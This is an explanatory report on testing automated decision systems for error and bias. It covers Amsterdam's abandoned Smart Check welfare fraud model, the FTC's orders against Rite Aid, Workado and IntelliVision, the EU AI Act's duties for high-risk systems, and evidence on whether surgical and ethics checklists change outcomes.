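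A missed error can hurt the applicant too, because the city may later demand the money back. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep vulnerable people out of debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Both kinds of error therefore fell largely on applicants, so the city would have had to weigh needless investigations against debts even if it cared only about applicants.

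### The model and its training cases

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects the score.

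Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators mostly see cases that a colleague already finds suspicious, so these were a poor sample of ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

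The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation, and an application can deserve a closer look even if it involves no wrongdoing. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect one group, the model could reproduce that bias.

The city could have built a more representative dataset by investigating applicants at random. But that would have meant searching the finances of many people nobody suspected, which was the harm the project was supposed to reduce. Until 2007, Amsterdam had sent staff to every applicant's home.

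### Reviewers, caseworkers and welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of data protection and human rights, as well as an ethics guide. The model could not reject anyone by itself. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff received training on the danger of trusting the model too much.

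The developers then measured the bias of the process they wanted to replace, which few others do. They found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Welfare recipients had a say through the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council's objections led the developers to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate. According to an account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

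The city carried on with the project. Elected city council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin.

### Four measures of fairness

To test for bias, the developers had to decide what counted as equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures of it for the original model, and the results conflict.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
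|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because its flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

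The city chose the false positive share. It reasoned that unjustified investigations do harm, so each group should bear an equal share of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that a measure of the model's efficiency rather than of its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also practical, since staff can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications.

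But it can conflict with the false positive rate. If b is the share of a group that really merits investigation, then

false positive rate = false positive share ÷ (1 − b).

The figures in the table imply that b was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in these data. If the city had reduced the false positive share to 13.7% for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants (0.137 ÷ 0.53) and 34% for non-Dutch applicants (0.137 ÷ 0.40). A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than a Dutch one. If the model's correct flags had stayed the same, the gap in the false discovery rate would also have widened, from 6 percentage points to about 12.

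No threshold removes this conflict as long as b differs between the groups and the model makes any false positives. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, though it still could not close them all. Somebody had to decide which inequality mattered most, and the city at least did so openly and gave its reasons.

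### The first result and the correction

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Nationality was not among the model's inputs, so other inputs must have partly served as proxies for it.

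The team knew the project would end if it could not correct the bias, and it used reweighting, which changes how much each training case counts. Among the cases labelled as worth investigating, the team gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. It did the opposite among the harmless cases.

In an invented example, the training data contain 100 people from each group, and 45 of the Western nationals and 60 of the non-Western ones carry the label. In a common version of the method, each labelled Western case counts as 1.17 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.88. Harmless Western and non-Western cases count as 0.86 and 1.19, respectively. Both groups then have the same weighted base rate, 52.5%, so details that only indicate nationality are less useful to the model. The method removes the original difference whether it came from biased caseworkers or from real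 differences between applications.

In the city's tests, the gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, much as the calculation above suggests. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap. A spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

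Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further division of the data leaves fewer cases to test, so a team can never check every combination.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran in spring and summer 2023, though sources differ on the exact months. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

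| | Original model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often |
| Sex | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did and be right more often. According to Lighthouse Reports, it mostly led to more investigations, and its flags were about as likely to be correct as the caseworkers' had been. The comparison is imperfect because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

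The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it gives no figures. The journalists' account deserves more weight on performance because it is based on counts the city supplied, although the two accounts may have used different baselines.

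The accounts may be closer on bias than they look. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, the figure would be less than 4%. So a 22% difference can be weak or fairly strong evidence of bias, depending on the number of wrongful flags. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The city had required itself to show that the model was fair, which is much harder than finding no proof that it was unfair.

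### Why the correction did not carry over

Lighthouse Reports infers that the extra flags came from a threshold that was too low, since a far larger share of the training cases than of the live ones merited investigation. For example, suppose that half of the training cases merited it, that 7% of live applications do, and that nothing else differs. A score of 0.56 in training means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by the live odds, 0.07 ÷ 0.93, gives odds of 0.096, so a live application with that score would have about a 9% chance of meriting investigation. The city could have avoided the extra flags by raising the threshold.

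Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know why the bias changed direction, and the following explanations are guesses. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021, so that weights chosen for the earlier group overcorrected for the later one. Investigators may have judged applications differently once their findings had consequences. Some of the change may have been chance. The pilot's pattern also matched the one the city had found among its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Something in the applications, or in how investigators judge them, might produce that pattern whether a caseworker or the model does the flagging.

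Bias results can depend on how the data is divided into training and test sets. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes tests of a model other than Smart Check. When the analysts mixed old and new cases before dividing them, their average measure of the gap in false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16. When the journalists asked the city to repeat its Smart Check analysis, it could not recreate the original division of the data. Some figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's own bias report, although the overall findings were the same. Smart Check's encouraging result before the pilot may have depended partly on which cases were in the test set.

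### Whether the process worked

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very hard to justify a system with such bias. The council agreed to the decision the following April.

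De Koning had admired the project because the city was willing to find out whether the model worked instead of insisting that it must. The process succeeded in that respect, since the city set a condition, tested the model on a limited number of people, and stopped when the model did not meet the condition. Microsoft's published rules would have let a team in that position write a plan for meeting the condition. In Amsterdam, someone outside the team made the decision and had to answer for it in public.

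The test involved real applicants, and some of them probably faced investigations that a caseworker would not have ordered. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague how the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council had also asked the city to stop. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the group had opposed the pilot partly because it might discriminate. De Koning thought the council would never have supported Smart Check, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be true, but it doesn't answer their argument about proportionality, which did not depend on the model's performance. The council had asked the city not to use a model at all,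 but the city treated its objections as suggestions for a better model and removed the variables members disliked.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was also dissatisfied that the cancellation sent the city back to a process that its own tests had shown to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. This criticism seems right, because if wrongly flagging women more often justified stopping the model, it also justified doing something about the caseworkers. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

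### Whether to score applicants at all

Review lists include questions about whether a system should exist. *Fair Algorithms*, a Dutch checklist, asks "Are there reasons why this algorithm should not be used?" A team that answers yes then considers whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Amsterdam completed a human rights assessment, a standard Dutch form with 57 questions, the first eight of which are under the heading "Why?"

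These questions are easy to answer from the developer's side. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) evaluated ten completed copies of the form for the Dutch interior ministry and found that organisations still too often filled it in from their own point of view rather than that of the people affected. The sample was small and came from five organisations that volunteered, so other copies may be worse. In Amsterdam, the people affected did give an answer, but they had no power to make the city act on it, and the elected council learned about the project too late to debate whether the city wanted it. IJmker called such questions "something you cannot put into a checkbox" and said they belong to politics or ethics.

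Bias tests can draw attention away from objections to using a system at all. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, considers an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and that became notorious for its higher false positive rate among Black defendants. Without that gap, people could still ask whether a court should detain anyone for a crime they might commit. Likewise, if Smart Check had treated every group alike, the Participation Council could still have objected that the city was searching everyone's records to find a few errors.

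*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes a 2020 case in which a court in The Hague stopped a national system for detecting welfare fraud because it found that the law behind the system did not fairly balance catching fraud against protecting privacy. Statistical tests are a poor guide to how a court would rule on discrimination. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) found that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far these tests overlap with the legal test, despite several handbooks, including one by Amsterdam itself.

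Opinion in the Netherlands remains divided on risk profiling. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants a ban on government risk profiling and has called on agencies to stop now (van Trigt, 2026). Better safeguards may not win over the people the systems score. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and left their basic opposition unchanged.

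When a city refuses to score applicants, caseworkers still decide whom to investigate. A city that rejects a model therefore has to defend its alternative, whether that is caseworkers' judgement, random checks or fewer checks. Amsterdam has not fully debated these alternatives. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check because the city could not rule out discrimination, and a pilot with better results might have led to a permanent system over the Participation Council's objections. Bodaar now says "Niente, zero, nada" to using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, but has also suggested that it may just be too early.

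De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A false positive from that system might only mean that someone receives an unnecessary letter.

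## Rite Aid's face recognition and the laws that require these questions

Amsterdam measured its model's errors and then abandoned it. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition on its customers for almost eight years and, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), never tested its accuracy. The FTC sued in December 2023, and Rite Aid settled without admitting the allegations, so they never went to trial.

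### The watchlist

The complaint, filed with the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), covers October 2012 to July 2020. Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people whom it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Cameras in hundreds of stores photographed customers, and software compared each face with the list. When a comparison scored above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. The instruction was usually to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one.

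The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never considered how a false match could harm a customer. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, the reaction of the media and customers.

Rite Aid also didn't ask either of its two vendors for test results, although the first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The company ran a pilot in a few stores before expanding, but didn't measure how many of the pilot's alerts were wrong.

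The pictures on the watchlist were often poor. Rite Aid's standards called for even lighting and a face turned to the camera, but one employee told a vendor that most of the pictures from the cameras were inadequate, partly because many crimes happened at night, when the cameras worked worst. Unlike Google's eye-screening system, which rejected bad photographs at some inconvenience to patients, Rite Aid added them to its watchlist, where a blurred face could match many people.

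Finally, Rite Aid did not track false positives. The first vendor's system could not record the outcome of an alert. The second vendor's system let employees mark a "bad match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded none for about two thirds of alerts.

### How a long watchlist produces false matches

Employees still recorded thousands of false matches in those months, and the pattern of alerts suggests many more. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match.

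The length of the list was part of the problem. Suppose a store has 1,000 customers a day and a watchlist of 10,000 people, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. The store makes 10 million comparisons a day and gets about 10 false alerts. If two people on the list also come in and the software recognises both, only 2 of the 12 alerts are correct. With a list of 500 local suspects, the store would get about one false alert every two days and would probably still recognise the same two people.

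Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" in its face recognition system, kept the pictures indefinitely, and sent stores alerts about people who had been enrolled thousands of miles away.

### The customers who were stopped

Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so upset. In another store, staff called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture they later described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Other customers had to leave without their medicines or were accused of theft in front of their children or colleagues.

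Areas where White people were not the largest group had about 20% of Rite Aid's stores but about 60% of the stores with face recognition. A store in one of these areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system as a store elsewhere. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were also more likely to have low scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. This is indirect evidence of unequal error rates, but Rite Aid had never compared the rates.

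The FTC asserts that the benefits did not outweigh these harms, but it does not estimate how many thefts the system prevented. An outsider therefore can't make the comparison of harms and benefits that Rite Aid allegedly skipped.

### Rite Aid's reply

Rite Aid rejected the allegations and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. The company also told The Record that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating.

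Rite Aid's "a limited number" and the FTC's "hundreds" may both be fair descriptions of how many stores used the system. The 130 stores that received alerts about one picture were a majority of those using it, which suggests a total below about 260 at that point, and the chain still had about 2,000 stores in 2023. The word "pilot" is harder to accept, because a company runs a pilot to find something out and Rite Aid didn't record most of the results.

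### What the order requires

The order bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years and requires it to delete the pictures and any models built from them. It also requires Rite Aid to answer the questions it skipped if it uses face recognition after the ban, or other automated security systems that use data about people's bodies or voices.

| Question | Duty under the order |
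|---|---|
| Error costs | Before use and every year, assess in writing what wrong results could do to customers |
| Fit of the data | Assess how closely the training data resemble the store's customers and conditions, and set quality standards for pictures |
| Accuracy | Before use and every year, test in conditions that closely match real use, and look for differences between groups |
| Monitoring | Record whether each result was wrong and what employees did about it |

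Rite Aid must also review its watchlist at least monthly and remove any picture linked to two or more wrong results. Under this rule, it would have removed the Bronx picture within weeks if employees had recorded the bad matches.

The order is stricter about launches than Microsoft's published standard. Rite Aid may not use a system without reliable scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate. The company must stop using a system if it has reason to believe that errors risk substantial injury or discrimination and it can't promptly fix the problem.

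Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023) that the order was a "baseline" for other companies. He added that some technologies should never be deployed, but that legislators would have to make that decision. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so nobody will find out how well its monitoring programme would have worked.

### Workado's AI detector

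Workado had evidence of accuracy, which Rite Aid lacked, but it was for the wrong kind of text. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers, students and other writers, for up to $49 a month. It advertised that the tool was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it only on summaries of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from tests on academic text. On other text, the students' published results showed an accuracy of 74.5% at best, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

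Chris Mufarrige, who heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the FTC announcement that the product did "no better than a coin toss". That slightly understates how well the students' model did. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI samples, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human samples, while a coin toss would have identified about half.

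The tool could still do a lot of damage in a classroom. Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, 10 of them written by AI. At those rates, the tool catches about 5 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 4 of the 90 honest students, so about 4 of the 9 accusations are false. Errors matter much less to a marketer who only wants to know whether an advert sounds robotic.

The order, which the FTC made final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' performance without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado must also post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, according to *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's analysis of the proposed order. Customers could then see, for example, if a test had used only academic papers.

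### IntelliVision's "millions of faces"

IntelliVision sells face recognition software for home security systems. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias" and credited this to training on millions of faces from around the world, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the training pictures showed only about 100,000 different people, and that IntelliVision had used software to make altered copies of those pictures.

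Ten altered copies of each face can train a system to handle shadows or a tilted head. But the copies don't add anyone new, so a group missing from the original 100,000 people is also missing from the million copies.

| IntelliVision's claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| Training on millions of faces | About 100,000 people, plus altered copies |
| No gender or racial bias | Error rates that differed by sex and region of birth |
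| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Outside the top 100 on one measure of missed matches |

The last two rows are based on public tests by NIST, the US standards institute. IntelliVision had submitted its software to these tests, according to the FTC complaint, and anyone could have compared its advertising with the results. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported in January 2025 that the order was final. The order bars such claims unless the company has competent and reliable testing to support them.

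All five commissioners supported the case, but Andrew Ferguson did not want it to define bias. He argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition, and that the definition is open to philosophical and political dispute. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in his view it needed evidence for every reasonable meaning. Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict, as they did in Amsterdam, so under Ferguson's rule a company would be wise to name the measure it used.

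### The FTC's change of direction

US law lets the FTC act against unfair and deceptive business practices. The Rite Aid case was about unfairness, which means causing substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Failing to take reasonable precautions was enough, even if Rite Aid hadn't lied to anyone. The other two cases were about deception and depended on what the companies had advertised.

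Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, and the agency has since become more cautious about AI cases that don't involve false claims by the company itself. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might unduly burden innovation. That December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It still pursues false claims about accuracy, as it did in the Workado case.

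The law on unfair practices has not changed, and a future commission could use it again. For now, a company that doesn't test its AI system and makes no advertising claims about it is probably less likely to face FTC action than it was in 2023.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, must answer the questions before selling it, whether or not it advertises the system. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. Safety-related AI in some regulated products also counts as high-risk. Face recognition like Rite Aid's would be on the high-risk list, and Amsterdam's welfare model probably would be too, but a detector for marketing copy would not.

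| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 (risks) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| 10 (data) | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose |
| 15 (accuracy) | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions |
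| 72 (monitoring after sale) | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan |

Article 10 also requires the provider to consider the place and setting where people will use the system. A provider that tested its software only on well-lit passport photographs would have trouble justifying its use with a pharmacy's night-time cameras. Under Article 15, a vendor could no longer sell such a system without stating its accuracy.

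A company in Rite Aid's position would be a deployer, with lighter duties. It would have to follow the system's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. For face recognition of this kind, the Act also generally forbids acting on a match until two trained people have separately confirmed it. At Rite Aid, one employee with an hour or two of training, or none, could order a customer to leave.

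The Act sets no numerical thresholds for "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data. European standards bodies are working out the details, and their delays were a main reason for postponing the duties. Until the standards exist, each provider has to set its own thresholds, much as Microsoft's teams do.

### The new start dates

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. As of December 2026, no provider has to meet these four articles yet.

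The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* take machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A warning system built into a forklift would probably come under those rules.

Other amendments simplify documentation duties for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also broaden the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This should make testing easier, because a developer needs to know people's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, and European law tightly restricts the use of that information.

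### Who checks the answers

For most systems on the high-risk list, including those for hiring, credit and welfare, no outside body has to review the provider's documents before the system gets the EU's CE mark. The provider reviews them against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the mark itself.

Face recognition is an exception. An independent body must assess the system unless the provider has fully applied official European standards, in which case the provider may choose to assess it itself. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure, which for many medical devices already involves an outside body.

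A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, even in a listed area, if the system only does something like a narrow preparatory task. The provider has to record its reasons, but it makes the first judgement alone. If it wrongly decides that the system isn't high-risk, it skips all the later questions. A wrong answer on Meta's internal questionnaire could have the same effect.

Providers must keep their documents for ten years. Unlike in a purely internal review, national authorities can demand these documents, along with access to the training and test data. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

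How much this threat matters depends on how often authorities inspect systems. If an authority picked 2% of systems at random each year, a system on sale for five years would have about a 10% chance of inspection (1 − 0.98⁵). Authorities could do better by following up complaints, but people can complain only if they know that a system has judged them. Rite Aid had told its employees not to reveal that it used face recognition.

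### Evidence that nobody collected

The Rite Aid case shows how useful a legal demand for records can be. The times and places of the alerts were enough to show that individual pictures had "matched" people on both coasts within a day, a check Rite Aid could have run years earlier.

But the FTC could not recover information that employees never recorded, so nobody can now calculate the false positive rate. Regulators therefore need companies to keep records before anything goes wrong. The FTC's order requires a recorded outcome for every result, and Rite Aid would have had to hand over its records within 14 days of a written request.

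A company may not keep records even when it is legally required to. Since 2010, an FTC order had required Rite Aid to have a written programme for protecting customers' personal information. The FTC alleges that the company nevertheless carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally and had no documents to support them.

The new order deals with this by requiring an outside assessor to review information security every two years, without relying mainly on what managers say. It has no such requirement for face recognition or similar systems, where Rite Aid would have written its own assessment and run or arranged its own tests. Bedoya warned that companies that break the law with such systems should expect to need an independent assessor for them as well. An assessor would probably have noticed that Rite Aid had no accuracy tests, or that Workado's came from academic papers.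 Subtler faults are harder to find by reviewing documents. Deloitte approved Amsterdam's project before the live pilot showed that the model was biased against women.

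## Studies of whether checklists change decisions

The EU's AI Act and the FTC's orders are based on the assumption that companies will sell safer products if they have to answer certain questions first. This is hard to test for software, but surgeons have been able to test a similar idea because hospitals already count deaths and complications.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item checklist that surgical teams confirm aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are reminders to check, for example, whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others require the team to talk to each other, with members introducing themselves by name and role and the surgeon explaining which steps could go wrong and how much blood the patient may lose.

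*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported a trial of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Each hospital had a local project leader, management support, staff training and a full-time data collector. The results were so good that thousands of hospitals soon adopted the checklist.

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at each hospital over two three-month periods, one ending three months before the hospital introduced its checklist and the other starting three months after.

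| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 volunteers in 8 countries | 101 in one province, under a reporting mandate |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

In the first study, deaths fell by almost half. In Ontario, they fell by about 8%, which could have been due to chance, and complications barely changed.

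### Why the results differed

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist and co-wrote the first study, argued in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small. A fifth of its operations were on eyes, and these are rarely fatal. He was partly right. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 20% in the odds of death to a rise of 3%, so the checklist may have done some good. If the observed fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But the study was large enough to rule out a fall of close to half.

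Other critics doubted that Ontario's surgeons were using the checklist, although hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and pioneer of patient safety research, wrote in an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* that the true figure was "undoubtedly much lower" because "gaming is universal". He added that whoever is responsible for the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked. Gawande points to Britain, where almost all hospitals reported adopting the checklist but observers saw staff carry out its critical parts in only 9% of cases.

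This explanation is plausible, but Urbach's team had no observers in operating rooms, so nobody knows how far it applies to Ontario. Gawande also says the province's programme involved no team training. The province had not required formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using an educational programme or some other special measure.

In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach's group replied that almost all its critics blamed the hospitals and few considered that the early studies might have exaggerated the benefit. Earlier research had suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths, and North American hospitals had required several of the checklist's steps for years. The group also warned that staff tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so a study that counts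 only patients with completed checklists will make the checklist look better than it is. That is a good criticism of some later studies, but Haynes and colleagues enrolled patients consecutively, whether or not staff had followed every step.

The results from individual hospitals in the first study suggest another explanation. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety steps.

- At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.
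- At one hospital in a rich country, staff already carried out all six steps for 94% of patients, and the checklist made no difference to that figure. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%.

The first hospital's improvement is easy to explain because it had been omitting a step that is known to work. The second hospital may have benefited from better communication, or its staff may have been more careful because they knew they were part of a study. Most Ontario hospitals were probably more like the second, but without the researchers' attention.

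Later studies have not settled the argument. In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick debated the evidence with Haynes and Gawande, who cited results from Scotland and South Carolina. In Scotland, surgical deaths fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist, with no such fall among patients who had no operation. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a programme of coaching and team training. Urbach and Dimick replied that South Carolina as a whole saw no improvement, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme differ from those that drop out. Haynes and Gawande largely accepted that teams able to improve are the most likely to use a checklist well.

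By then researchers had published only one randomised trial, from two Norwegian hospitals. It found fewer complications but no clear fall in deaths. According to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, the trial left out about a quarter of operations in the checklist group because staff had not followed the checklist. This weakens the trial, because the excluded patients may have been the sickest.

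*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a similar gap between what staff do and what happens to patients. It covers more than 160,000 mothers and babies in India, Indonesia and Pakistan. Staff with the checklist followed recommended practices more often, by 24 percentage points, but deaths did not differ across the full sample. Stillbirths were less common where observers saw staff using the checklist. The checklist may have prevented some stillbirths, or those clinics may have been better run.

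### Early experiments with software developers

The best-known experiments on developers predate today's AI agents. They also measured what people said they would do or what they noticed, rather than what happened to users.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company valued strong ethical standards. The others read that it followed the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 difficult situations, most based on real dilemmas developers had posted online.

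The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software to cheat emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code still said they would build such software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it. The groups were small, so the results don't rule out that the code reduced the share by as much as 13 percentage points.

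Remembering the scandal may have had more effect. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards had agreed to build the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. This comparison was not randomized, so the students who remembered the scandal may simply have cared more about ethics. Still, a concrete example of harm might influence decisions more than a general principle does.

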